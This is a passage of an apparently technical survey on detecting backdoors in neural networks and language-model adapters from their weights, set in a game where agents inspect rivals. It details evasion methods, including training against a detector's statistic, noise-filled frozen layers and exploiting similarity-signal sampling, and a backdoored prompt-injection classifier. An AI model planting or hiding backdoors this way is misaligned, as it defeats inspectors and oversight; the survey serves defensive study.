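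An AUC does not determine the acceptance rate *a* or the false acceptance rate *f*, because both depend on where the player sets the threshold. For a rough conversion, suppose the scores of clean and backdoored networks follow bell curves of equal width, and the player accepts 90% of clean networks. The average AUC of 0.89 then gives an *f* of about 0.33, and the worst AUC in the table, 0.756, gives about 0.62. With G = 3, the earlier calculation gave an upper limit of 0.6 on *f* for an opponent that defects in every match, so the average result is well within the limit and the worst slightly exceeds it.

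Backdoors that rarely activate are easier to deter by this measure. For a trigger that appears in a tenth of matches, deterrence required the reader to accept backdoored networks only 3 percentage points less often than honest ones. Even in the worst task, the required difference would be about 28 points. Against this attacker, a detector as good as the randomised MNTD would make planting a backdoor unprofitable.

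However, this attacker was fairly weak because it trained against only one detector of its own. A stronger attacker could draw hundreds of detectors, train its network to evade most of them, and test candidates on fresh draws before submitting the best. The AUC also averages over all the attacker's networks, while an attacker needs only one that evades detection. The 0.89 is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well the randomised detector would do against a determined attacker.

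### When the draw must happen

The random numbers must be drawn after both players have submitted their networks, and the queries must then be tuned to those numbers. For digits, training the original meta-classifier and its queries took about two minutes, and the randomised version should take about as long. The host would have to allow this computation between submission and play.

The tuning also needs the shadow models. If a player's agent carried all 4,096 of them, it would contain over a billion numbers just to judge rivals of 281,000 weights each. MNTD still worked well with 256 shadow models, which would reduce the total to about 72 million. It might be better for the host to keep a public collection of shadow models and supply the random numbers once submissions close. Publishing the collection would help the attacker little, since the test already assumed that the attacker could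 build a detector by the same method.

A player could avoid the delay by preparing many detectors in advance and picking one at random during the match, but the rival could read the whole set and train against all of it. A hundred detectors with ten queries each would examine a digit classifier's ten outputs at 1,000 points, or 10,000 numbers in total. That is far fewer than the network's 281,000 weights, so one crafted opponent might evade every detector.

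Xu and colleagues suggest saving time by using one random draw for a whole batch of networks. This is safe if the attacker submits every network before the draw, but less safe in a series of matches. An agent's action can reveal its reader's verdict, which a rival could use to improve its next submission. Players who meet repeatedly would need a new draw each time either of them changes its network.

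### Traces in the weights

MNTD's weakness might come from using only a network's outputs. A player who has the rival's weights can also search them for the traces that ordinary backdoors leave, though cryptographic backdoors are designed to hide such traces.

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, examined only the final layer of image classifiers. This layer has a row of weights for each class and computes the class's score by multiplying that row by the previous layer's outputs. Those outputs come from ReLU units and are never negative, so training on an image tends to raise the weights in the row for its labelled class and lower those in the other rows. To plant a backdoor, the attacker takes images from every class and labels them as the target class. These images also raise the weights in the target's row, so its average weight tends to end up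 unusually high.

The test compares the average weights of the rows. It divides the gap between the highest and second-highest averages by the gap between the highest and lowest:

Q = (highest − second highest) / (highest − lowest).

A large Q means that one class stands out. This needs no data, no shadow models and almost no computing time.

The main sample was 676 networks, 174 of them backdoored, from TrojAI, a public collection of clean and backdoored networks. For triggers made of small coloured shapes, the test missed 2% of backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. For triggers that apply a photo filter to the whole image, Fields and colleagues write that the test missed 2% of backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 9% of clean ones, but their table shows that it missed 16% at that false alarm rate. The test made no errors on a separate set of 20 clean and 40 backdoored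 traffic sign classifiers. It also found the target class in four of five networks that other researchers had published with a subtler type of backdoor.

Fields and colleagues then trained traffic sign networks to hide the outlier, and it disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the trigger's success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%. The evasion left a new trace, because many weights in the target's row now had nearly the same small negative value. Fields and colleagues consider this trace easy to spot, but the networks had been trained to defeat only the first test, and an attacker who knew about the new trace could try to remove it too.

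The Q test would not work for a network with two actions, because the second-highest average is also the lowest and Q is always 1. Even with more actions, the result depends on the scale of the units in the previous layer, which can change without affecting behaviour. Suppose the target's row has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, with an average of 0.5, while another row has 0.1 and 0.3, with an average of 0.2. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes none of the outputs. But the target's average is now 0.095 and the other row's is 0.155, so the target no longer stands out. A reader could prevent this by converting every network to a standard scale before applying the test.

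Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, used more of the network. They condensed each layer's weights into 2,000 numbers by random projection, then separated the result into a few underlying patterns with a technique common in brain imaging. They trained an ordinary classifier to detect backdoors from these patterns, using 400 digit-recognition networks, and tested it on another 50. Half of the 450 networks were backdoored. The classifier achieved an AUC of 0.91.

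All the backdoored digit networks had the same backdoor, in which a white square in the corner made the network classify a 0 as a 9. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect only that backdoor, rather than backdoors in general. A second, more varied test used networks that locate objects in photographs, with triggers that made objects disappear or changed their labels. With 144 networks for training and 144 for testing, the AUC was 0.89. Hossain and Oates didn't test an adaptive attacker.

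A third approach learns what clean weights look like and flags anything unusual, so the defender needs no examples of backdoors. Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, applied it to face recognition. They fitted a statistical model to one layer of 18 clean networks and tested it on 12 other clean networks and 22 with backdoors. Each backdoor let one particular person pass as another using a trigger, such as a flower or a small white square. The detector achieved an AUC of 1.0, but they too did not test it against an adaptive attacker.

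This perfect score comes from favourable conditions. All the networks started from the same pretrained weights and only their last two layers were trained further, so each part of the layer stayed near its counterpart in the other networks. The best statistical model had as many clusters as the layer had weight vectors, which suggests that each vector had its own typical position. Networks trained from different starting points would not line up like this. The training also gave extra weight to the two people involved in a backdoor. If the clean networks' training had no equivalent, the detector may have relied partly on that difference.

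The method might suit players who all fine-tune one public model by an agreed procedure. Otherwise, learning only from clean networks is less reliable. Xu and colleagues tested a version of MNTD without backdoored shadow models, and its AUC ranged from almost 1 on blended triggers in electricity records to chance or below on film reviews and on blended triggers in digits.

The scores for matrix factorisation and the model of clean weights are comparable to the 0.97 that MNTD scored before anyone tried to evade it. They show that a detector can find traces left by attackers who ignore it. In the two studies where the detectors' designers also attacked them adaptively, they evaded every detector they could inspect in full. Only the randomised MNTD, part of which the attacker had to guess, kept working.

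### How much a backdoor has to change

A weight-reading detector can only work if a backdoor changes the weights in a recognisable way. Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, measured how small the changes can be. They took trained networks and trained them further to add a backdoor, keeping every weight within a fixed distance of its original value.

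In one photograph classifier with 56 layers, changing each weight by at most 0.005 was enough to make the trigger work 99.9% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 93.3% to 92.0%, and the overall change was 5.7% of the size of the original weights (measured as the square root of the sum of squares). Deeper networks needed smaller changes. With a limit of 0.002 per weight, the trigger worked 18% of the time in a network with 20 layers, 37% with 32 layers and 75% with 56.

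Text classifiers changed even less. When weight changes were limited to 0.01 in a network that judges film reviews, the trigger worked 92% of the time and the weights changed by 0.54% overall, but accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 80.0% to 75.8%. When Garg and colleagues removed the limit, the trigger always worked, accuracy was 79.8%, and the weights still changed by only 0.67%. An attacker may therefore do better to leave weight changes unlimited than to keep them as small as possible.

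Garg and colleagues did not run a detector on these networks, so the results don't show that the backdoors would escape one. They do show that the size of the change is a poor clue, since separately trained clean networks usually differ by far more than 0.67%. A reader has to recognise a pattern instead, as the Q test does. If the original network is public, a reader can calculate the difference, but it would still have to distinguish harmful changes from those made by honest fine-tuning.

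The amount by which a backdoor changes a network's *task* may be a better guide to whether a detector will find it. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, describe a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and outputs. A clean network's task has one distribution, and the task that a backdoored network learns has another, which includes inputs with the trigger and the outputs that the attacker wants for them. The distance between the two is

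sup (E₁[h(x, y)] − E₂[h(x, y)]),

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over the two distributions, and the supremum is over every function *h* that gives each pair of input *x* and output *y* a score from 0 to 1. If no scoring rule can separate the pairs, the distance is 0. If some rule separates them perfectly, it is 1. Tang and colleagues then rescale the distance so that they can compare attacks that affect different shares of the inputs.

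They trained 800 clean and 4,800 backdoored image classifiers, using six attacks on four datasets, and tested six detectors on them. For each attack and dataset, they rescaled the best detector's accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. The correlation between this score and the rescaled distance was 0.978.

These are only 24 combinations, and they fall into three groups. Four attacks had distances above 0.9 and were almost always detectable, one had distances around 0.65 and scores around 0.7, and the sixth, which the researchers designed to have a small distance, had distances around 0.38 and scores of 0.18 to 0.30. Groups so far apart can easily produce a high correlation. But Tang and colleagues also varied the distance in nine steps within a single attack on photographs, and detection again became easier as the distance grew. At small distances, the detectors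 did worse than expected from the distance, which the researchers take as a sign that better detectors are possible.

MNTD distinguished the five older types of backdoored network from clean ones with 84% to 100% accuracy, but scored only 51% to 55% on the new type. Drawing queries at random would probably not have helped much. It protects a detector from attackers who prepare for particular queries, but adds little if a backdoored network responds almost like a clean one whichever queries are used.

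Tang and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about training, that a small distance limits how much a backdoored network's outputs can differ from a clean network's on inputs with the trigger. For weights, they prove only that a large distance forces a large change, so a backdoor with a small distance could still leave an obvious mark in them, as the evasion of the Q test did. They class two of the six detectors as weight-based, but both also rely on running the network, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reader trained on the weights themselves would have done better.

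In the dilemma, a backdoor is useful only if it turns cooperation into defection, which limits how similar the two tasks can be. How strict this limit is depends on how the host converts outputs into actions. Suppose a trigger lowers a network's probability of cooperating from 0.95 to 0.45. If the host always plays the more probable action, the network switches from certain cooperation to certain defection. If the host draws the action at random with those probabilities, the chance of defection rises by only 0.5, and the attacker gains half as much. Random actions would therefore make a subtle backdoor less useful to the attacker, but honest networks would have to be very confident in cooperating to avoid defecting by accident.

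## Tests of weight inspection at scale and on language models

The designers of most detectors described so far tested them on networks they had trained or selected themselves, usually a few hundred at a time. In TrojAI, by contrast, one group built backdoored networks and others competed to detect them. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020, and the networks that Fields and colleagues examined came from it. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 trained networks, about half of them backdoored.

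### Hidden networks and submitted detectors

The programme ran in rounds, each devoted to one kind of task. A test team trained clean and backdoored networks and, in most rounds, split them into three sets. It published the first set with labels so that the competing teams could train their detectors. It kept the second set on its own servers and ran the teams' detectors on it, using isolated machines without internet access. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours and see its score, so it could tune its detector to the hidden networks. The test team held back the third set to measure the extent of this tuning.

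Like TrojAI's detectors, a player's reader has to judge networks it has never seen. But in TrojAI the detectors' designers could try repeatedly, whereas in the dilemma the attacker can keep trying against a fixed reader.

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A badly trained network may consistently misclassify one category, which can look like a backdoor, so the test team released only networks that met an accuracy standard. Even accurate clean networks sometimes learned shortcuts that an attacker could exploit, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". A strict reader might reject an honest player's network because it contains one.

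### Scores by task

The competing teams mainly used two methods. *Trigger inversion* runs the suspect network and searches for an input pattern that makes it misbehave. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful method, especially for larger networks, but it takes a lot of computation for each network. *Weight analysis* examines the weights without running the network.

One team computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean and spread of the weights and their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches inputs along its main directions. The team then trained a standard classifier on these statistics. Another team joined all of a network's weights into one list, selected the 1,000 most informative, and trained a linear classifier on them. The table gives each method's AUC where available, and the linear classifier's AUC is for its basic configuration.

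| Round and task | Layer statistics | Linear classifier | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12, malware | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-like agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, game-like agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
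| 17, malware | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18, malware | 0.72 | – | – |

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small networks when the inspector has reference models, and is much less effective on large, complex ones. A large network has many weights that its task barely needs, so a backdoor can spread across them in changes too small to stand out. When the programme's researchers kept the data and the type of trigger the same, detection became less accurate as the networks grew.

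Size can't be the only factor, though. Judging by file sizes, the question-answering networks were about twice as large as the object detectors in round 13, yet their backdoors were much easier to find. Another backdoor detector also failed completely on round 13. Reese and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that that round's triggers were too varied to leave a consistent mark. A player's reader would face the same difficulty, because rivals can choose any trigger.

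A more sophisticated reader did not necessarily do better. A third team built readers that ignore neuron order. In round 12, where the suspects were small networks that detect malware in PDF files, the version that read raw weights achieved an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the same team's histogram-based version and 0.99 for simple layer statistics. Reading raw weights also took so much memory that a graphics card with 24 gigabytes could not process ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights each.

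Techniques that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took the teams substantial work.

### Backdoored agents

TrojAI's closest equivalents to game-playing opponents were agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The programme built 1,912 of these agents for four tasks, none of which was a game between two learning players.

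In LavaWorld, the agent crosses a grid to reach a green square and must avoid a line of lava. It sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it. The trigger multiplies every number in the agent's observation by one constant and adds another. During training, backdoored agents earned rewards for reaching the green square when the trigger was absent and for entering the lava when the trigger was present.

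Randomised LavaWorld scatters the lava across the grid, and the trigger is a cross of five lava squares. This pattern is rare but can appear in an ordinary game, so an attacker doesn't need to tamper with what the agent observes. Once the agent has seen the cross, it tries to enter one of those five squares.

On LavaWorld, layer statistics achieved an AUC of 0.99, the linear classifier 1.00, and the third team's histogram-based reader 0.98. On Randomised LavaWorld, layer statistics achieved 0.95, the linear classifier between 0.81 and 0.89 depending on its settings, and the best competing detector 1.00. The Randomised LavaWorld agents were about 200 times larger by file size and also had a subtler trigger, so these results don't show whether the size or the trigger made detection harder.

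Under the bell-curve assumption used for MNTD, a reader that accepts 90% of honest networks would accept about 15% of backdoored ones if its AUC is 0.95, and about 33% if its AUC is 0.89. Both rates are well below the 60% limit for G = 3, at least while attackers ignore the reader.

The weight-analysis chapter gives no scores for the other two tasks, but their triggers would suit a repeated game, where an opponent could deliver a similar trigger through its first few moves. In Colorful Memory, the agent sees a pattern of wall colours early on and must remember it until it chooses between two corridors. In a task based on Safety Gymnasium, a wheeled robot drives towards a target among moving bystanders. If the bystanders flank or follow the robot in a particular formation, it heads for an obstacle instead.

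The test team also looked for agents that would learn, without anyone planting a backdoor, to behave well under observation and misbehave later. The team found none in the simple environments it tried, though it easily planted the behaviour through altered training data or imitation.

The clean agents in these rounds pursued the same goal whatever they saw, but even an honest conditional cooperator switches between two behaviours, so a player's reader would have to distinguish that legitimate switch from a hidden one. Trigger inversion has a similar problem, because a search for inputs that make a conditional cooperator defect will succeed even if the network is honest.

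### The value of a known starting point

Developers often *fine-tune* a pretrained model, training it further for their own purpose. The result stays close to the original, so an inspector who has the original can subtract its weights and examine only the changes. Reese and colleagues write that this made detection significantly easier. The test team therefore trained networks from scratch whenever it could, to make the test harder and the networks more varied.

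Subtraction raised the linear classifier's AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10, from 0.97 to 0.99 in round 11 and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15. It did not change the scores in either round with agents, possibly because those agents had no common starting point to subtract.

When networks don't start from the same weights, the inspector also has to deal with differences in neuron order. The programme's researchers tested the linear classifier on networks from a 2022 public competition that had started from random weights. Its AUC was 0.54 on digit classifiers, which is close to chance, and 0.44 on traffic sign classifiers, which is no better than chance.

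The researchers sorted the numbers in each weight matrix by size, which removes the effect of neuron order but also discards each weight's position. Sorting raised the AUC to 0.87 for the digit classifiers, to 0.90 for the traffic sign classifiers, and from 0.71 to 1.0 for one set of photograph classifiers. For fine-tuned networks, whose weight positions already matched, sorting made the results worse, lowering the AUC for one architecture from 1.0 to 0.80.

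Sorting also worked with few examples. On small classifiers of clothing images, the AUC was above 0.95 with only 20 training networks. It reached 0.99 when the test backdoors had a different trigger from those in training.

These results are the most encouraging for a player who meets an unrelated network, but the tests covered a narrower range of cases than the dilemma. Each of the competition's tasks used a single architecture, and there were 250 labelled networks in total. Sorting also doesn't protect against an attacker who rescales ReLU neurons.

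### Adapters for language models

Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved problem. A trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, and there are far too many possible texts to search. The programme built fewer than 200 large language models, all by fine-tuning. Three studies from 2026 focus on fine-tuned models and use the original model, which is known.

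Two of them examine *LoRA adapters*, small add-ons that developers share online. An adapter leaves the original model's weights alone and adds to some of its matrices a change

ΔW = BA,

where B and A are much smaller matrices. In an adapter of rank 16, each change can act along at most 16 independent directions. An inspector has nothing to subtract here, because the adapter is itself the difference from the original model.

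In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expected a backdoor to concentrate the LoRA's change to the weights in fewer directions, because a backdoor is a simple rule such as "if this word appears, output that one". They examined the four attention matrices in one layer, which control how the model combines information from different words. For each matrix they computed five numbers: the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values, and how heavy-tailed the individual entries are.

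The third and fourth numbers measure how concentrated the singular values are. For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a largest share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, while three equal values give 0.33 and 1.10. The detector is a logistic regression on the resulting 20 numbers, so it never runs the model.

The study used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, with a separate detector for each. The researchers built each detector using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 more of each kind. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly. No single type of measurement would have been enough. The best measurement differed by model, and its average AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.98.

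With 50 adapters of each kind, a perfect score is compatible with true error rates of up to about 6%. The test also favoured the detector, because the test backdoors used the same two kinds of trigger as the training examples, a rare token and the phrase "Important update:". Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues state that they assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the detector. An adaptive attacker could spread the change over more directions or place the backdoor in matrices the detector doesn't read.

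### Reading weights compared with testing behaviour

A good score on one model may not carry over to another. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a language model. A backdoor made the adapter label an attack as harmless if the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Adding 25 doctored examples to the 546 ordinary ones was enough for the trigger to work every time.

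Lelle compared two ways of detecting the backdoor, using 34 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 4 clean and 30 backdoored. The weight-based method measures the size of the change to each matrix, adjusts for the matrix's dimensions, and calculates how much these sizes vary across the adapter. It separated the clean adapters from the backdoored ones perfectly.

The behavioural method adds 21 phrases to the start of known attacks and records how often the adapter classifies the attacks as harmless. It was also perfect when the phrases included any reference to an RFC, a type of internet standards document, even if the exact trigger was missing. After Lelle removed these references, the AUC of the method's two measures fell to 0.91 and 0.93. With thresholds that produced no false alarms, the measures detected 25 and 26 of the 30 backdoored adapters.

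On Qwen 2.5 7B, Lelle tested 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters. The weight-based AUC dropped to 0.65, and no similar measurement exceeded 0.70, but the behavioural method still worked with the threshold from the smaller model. At this size, the random starting point of training affected the measured weights more than the number of doctored examples did. Some of the adapters were trained on as few as three doctored examples, so weaker backdoors may explain part of the drop in AUC.

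The weight-based method also depended on the adapter's rank. A threshold set at rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The measurement still scored backdoored adapters higher than clean ones at each rank, and an adapter's rank is public, so an inspector could set a separate threshold for each rank. On Llama 3.2 1B, the original measurement was close to chance (AUC 0.56), while the average size of the changes perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters in a set of six. An inspector would need labelled examples to know which measurement to use.

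If an AUC of 0.65 is converted to acceptance rates as before, a reader that accepts 90% of honest networks would accept about 77% of backdoored ones, a difference of 13 percentage points. That is too small to deter a constant defector when G = 3, since the reader could accept at most 60% of them. It is enough to deter a backdoor triggered in a random tenth of equally important matches, which requires a difference of only 3 points. If the triggered matches had ten times the stakes, the required difference would be about 16 points, slightly more than the reader achieves.

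Players can test their opponents' behaviour instead of inspecting their weights only if they have a test phrase close enough to the trigger. The RFC backdoor responded to almost any RFC reference but only 17% of the time to similar references to other standards. When Lelle used a trigger that mentions an administrator's token, no other phrase in the standard test set activated the backdoor. All the results for the 1.5B and 7B models rely on only four clean adapters per model, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 50% even though Lelle observed none.

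### Recovering a trigger from the weights

Detectors usually indicate only that a backdoor is likely. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to identify part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The paper tests small language models fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities. When a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" came before the question, a backdoored model agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested.

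The method looks for a *token*, a word or piece of a word, to which the fine-tuned weights have become unusually sensitive. The inspector needs the original model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. One clean version serves as the reference, and the inspector subtracts its weights from the suspect's to get ΔW. The original model supplies *x*(k), the list of numbers that token k normally produces at the entrance to a given layer. The token's raw score is

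σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

taken over the matrices that receive this input. It measures how strongly the difference between the two models affects the processing of that token.

Raw scores are nearly useless because some tokens score highly in every fine-tuned version. Two unrelated clean versions had scores with a correlation of 0.78. The inspector therefore computes the same score for every pair among the other five clean versions and uses their mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) to calculate

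z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common token usually scores 9 with a standard deviation of 1, and "ledger" usually scores 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If they score 9.5 and 2.6 in the suspect, the common token has the higher raw score, but its *z* is 0.5, while "ledger" has a *z* of 6. The method takes each token's highest *z* across every second layer of the first nine and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters.

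Khilar finalized the procedure before using it on new triggers. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top token out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 was part of the trigger. Khilar compared the two scores on three backdoors, and *z* identified the trigger in all three while the raw score identified it in none.

### Normalisation and camouflage

The inspector can also use this score to test whether a model has a backdoor. The test flags a model if the highest *z* of any token exceeds a threshold, the highest value found in clean models kept out of the calibration. It flagged every backdoored model but also two of six clean ones, which Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). These two exceeded the threshold by only 5% and 6%.

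A likely reason is that slow training changes a model very little. After the inspector subtracts the reference, most of what remains is the reference's own training, which doesn't look like the difference between two normally trained models. To correct for this, Khilar rescaled each model's changes to the typical size for clean models before subtracting. With this normalisation, none of the six clean models exceeded the threshold, and the method still detected every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects.

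Six clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the true rate could still be as high as 39%. But the two errors matter for the dilemma because honest developers will not all use the same training settings. If a reader rejected a third of honest networks, *a* would be at most 0.67, and the limit on *f* for G = 3 would fall from 0.6 to 0.44.

Khilar also tested attackers who try to hide the backdoor. One attacker freezes the first six layers while planting it, which forces the backdoor into later layers. Unchanged layers are suspicious, so the attacker then retrains the frozen ones on clean data as camouflage. Khilar tried five strengths of camouflage on GPT-2-medium, and the detection scores were identical each time. The highest *z* was always in layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0), which the camouflage never changed.

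The camouflage therefore failed because it was in the wrong layers, and Khilar had chosen which layers to scan knowing that this attack would leave a signal there. Freezing the first 13 layers instead, and filling them with random noise or with changes copied from a clean model, defeated trigger recovery in all 16 models tested. The copied changes destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but noise left it fully effective in all eight. Scanning more layers didn't solve the problem, because clean models also produce high scores in some layers, which can hide the real signal.

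### An attacker who trains against the statistic

The most damaging attack made the detector's own formula part of training. While planting the backdoor, the attacker minimised

task loss + λ × sum of ‖ΔW x(trigger)‖²,

where ΔW is now the change from the original model and λ sets how strongly training suppresses the trace. The attacker needs only the original model, not the inspector's clean versions. Khilar tried this with two triggers and four values of λ. The backdoor worked every time, accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%, and the method never recovered the trigger.

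These eight models are weight-space adversarial examples. Their backdoors stayed effective when they evaded detection because the method measures a by-product of the backdoor, which an attacker can remove separately. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights of a backdoored model to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

A trace remained in all eight models. Part of the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned in each model, but another token had the highest score overall. An inspector who looked at the top token in each place would have found it, though Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms this would cause. A player only needs to detect a backdoor, without identifying its trigger. The detection run with 50 suspects didn't include this attacker, so it remains unclear whether the simpler test would have caught these models.

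Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument that if an attacker plants a backdoor through training examples, someone with the weights can reconstruct its trigger, because the trigger must be simple enough for training to learn. The cryptographic backdoors that no efficient reader can detect avoid this limit because their makers construct the weights directly. A player who submits its own network can do the same.

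### Meeting an unrelated network

The inspectors in these studies had help that a player might lack.

| Study | Known original model | Clean examples | Backdoored examples | Attackers adapted to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | Only in rounds with fine-tuned networks | From one to several hundred per round | From one to several hundred per round | No |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Yes | 400 per model | 100 per model | No |
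| Lelle | Yes | 4 for each Qwen model | 30 for the 1.5B model, 19 for the 7B model | No |
| Khilar | Yes | About 6 | None needed | Yes, and some succeeded |

A player would know the original model only if its rival had fine-tuned a public one. That is plausible for agents built on language models, and a host could require it by accepting only adapters for a named model. All players could then subtract that model's weights, and their readers would have far fewer numbers to process. But this rule would exclude anyone who had built an agent another way, and the attacker would also have the original model, which is all that Khilar's last attack requires.

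Clean examples are hard to obtain. A player can train its own honest conditional cooperators, but these show only what its own methods produce. An unfamiliar learning rate caused false alarms in Khilar's study, and an unfamiliar rank made Lelle's detector reject every clean adapter. Two developers who have not shared training details could easily reject each other's honest agents. They could avoid some of these errors by publishing their settings and a few clean versions with each agent, although a dishonest developer could publish misleading ones.

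Backdoored examples are easier to obtain, because a player can plant its own backdoors in shadow models. But those backdoors may not resemble the attacker's, and the perfect scores for LoRA adapters came from tests with familiar kinds of trigger. Under mutual transparency, a player also cannot assume that an attacker will ignore the network that inspects the attacker's weights.

If the rival's network has a different architecture as well as a different origin, the player has nothing to subtract and the positions of the weights don't correspond. The player could wait until it sees the architecture and then train shadow models of the same design, as far as the host's timetable and its own computing budget allow. This might take hours for small networks, but almost no player could train even 20 large language models from scratch, the number of examples that sufficed for clothing classifiers.

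## Experiments with agents that condition on each other

The detectors in the previous section judged networks without playing against them. In a few other experiments, two agents each receive information about the other and then choose actions that affect both. These experiments test whether agents can learn conditional cooperation. They provide less evidence about deception because most include no opponent built to mislead.

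### Learning to cooperate with similar networks

The theorems on similarity-based cooperation concern players who see a single number that measures how much their two policies differ. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also tests experimentally whether neural networks can learn to use such a number. The experiments use a *high-dimensional Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed to make cooperation itself hard to learn.

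In this game, a player's action is a function that turns 10 input numbers into 3 outputs. One fixed function, f_C, counts as full cooperation, and another, f_D, counts as full defection. A player's payoff is

−[d(own action, f_D) + G × d(rival's action, f_C)] / d(f_C, f_D),

where d is the average distance between two functions' outputs. The researchers set G to 5. Two full cooperators then get −1 each, and two full defectors get −5 each. A full defector gets 0 against a full cooperator, who gets −6. These are the payoffs of the ordinary dilemma for G = 5, with 6 subtracted from each. An action that resembles neither function is bad for both players, so payoffs can fall below those of mutual defection.

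Each policy is a network of about 9,000 weights. It receives the 10 numbers and a signal, *y*. This signal is the average distance between the two networks' outputs on 50 sampled inputs, plus random noise between 0 and 0.1, so it compares the networks' behaviour rather than their weights.

Training had two stages. In pretraining, which the researchers call *Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random*, each network learned to do well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. The second stage lasted 1,000 turns. The two networks alternated, with one adjusting its weights to raise its own payoff while the other stayed fixed.

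| | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 28 | 26 |
| Runs that ended in partial cooperation | 26 | 0 |
| Average payoff | −2.77 | −5.26 |
| Standard deviation | 1.19 | 0.20 |

With pretraining, the average payoff was 56% of the way from mutual defection to full cooperation. Outcomes varied widely, and the lowest payoff in a successful run, −4.85, was barely better than mutual defection. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation once they began training against each other.

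Pretraining matters because a network benefits from conditional cooperation only when its rival already cooperates conditionally. Against any other rival, a network does best by defecting, so selfish training does not push networks toward the conditional strategy. The cold starts in *Parametric Open Source Games* failed for a similar reason.

The researchers also checked whether the final networks were close to an equilibrium. They changed each network's weights slightly at random 10,000 times and looked for changes that raised its payoff. They found three in one successful run and none in the other successful runs. Immediately after pretraining, nearly half of such changes had raised the payoff. The test did not cover the large changes that an attacker could make.

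### An opponent that exploits the sampling

The researchers warn that learning to tell copies from random networks will often not prepare an agent for "uncooperative but trained (not randomly sampled) opponents". They suspect their agents sometimes cooperate with opponents too different from themselves. A random network is easy to recognise because its outputs differ from a copy's almost everywhere, but a crafted opponent's outputs would differ only where this helps it.

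How much an opponent could gain in this way depends on which inputs the signal uses to compare the two networks. The following calculation is original. It uses the experiments' payoffs and sampling method, but it assumes that f_C and f_D are a distance of 1 apart on every input and that the signal averages over many samples instead of 50.

Suppose the victim cooperates fully at *y* = 0, and its cooperation falls linearly to zero at *y* = 1. Two copies of this network receive only the noise, which averages 0.05, so each is 95% cooperative and earns −(0.95 + 5 × 0.05) = −1.2.

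The host measures the difference between two networks by feeding them sampled values of *y*. According to the paper's appendix, each sample is the sum of two random draws between 0 and 0.1, so values near 0.1 are common and values near 0 or 0.2 are rare. In a match between copies, however, *y* is a single draw between 0 and 0.1. Values below 0.02 therefore make up 20% of those that occur in such matches but only 2% of the samples.

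An attacker fails if it copies the victim at every measured difference except those below 0.02, where it defects. This planned defection raises the measured difference to about 0.02. Both players then see values between 0.02 and 0.12, so the attacker almost never sees a value at which it would defect.

The attacker can exploit the same shift. Suppose the opponent copies the victim when *y* is below 0.142 and defects when it is higher. Only 17% of samples lie above 0.142, and the measured difference is 0.142. With the noise added, both players see values between 0.142 and 0.242, so the opponent defects in every match. The victim sees an average of 0.192 and still cooperates 81% of the time. The opponent earns −5 × 0.192 = −0.96, 0.24 more than an honest copy, and the victim's payoff drops from −1.2 to −5.81.

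The victim could defend itself by reacting more strongly. If its cooperation fell to zero by about *y* = 0.75, this attack would no longer benefit the attacker.

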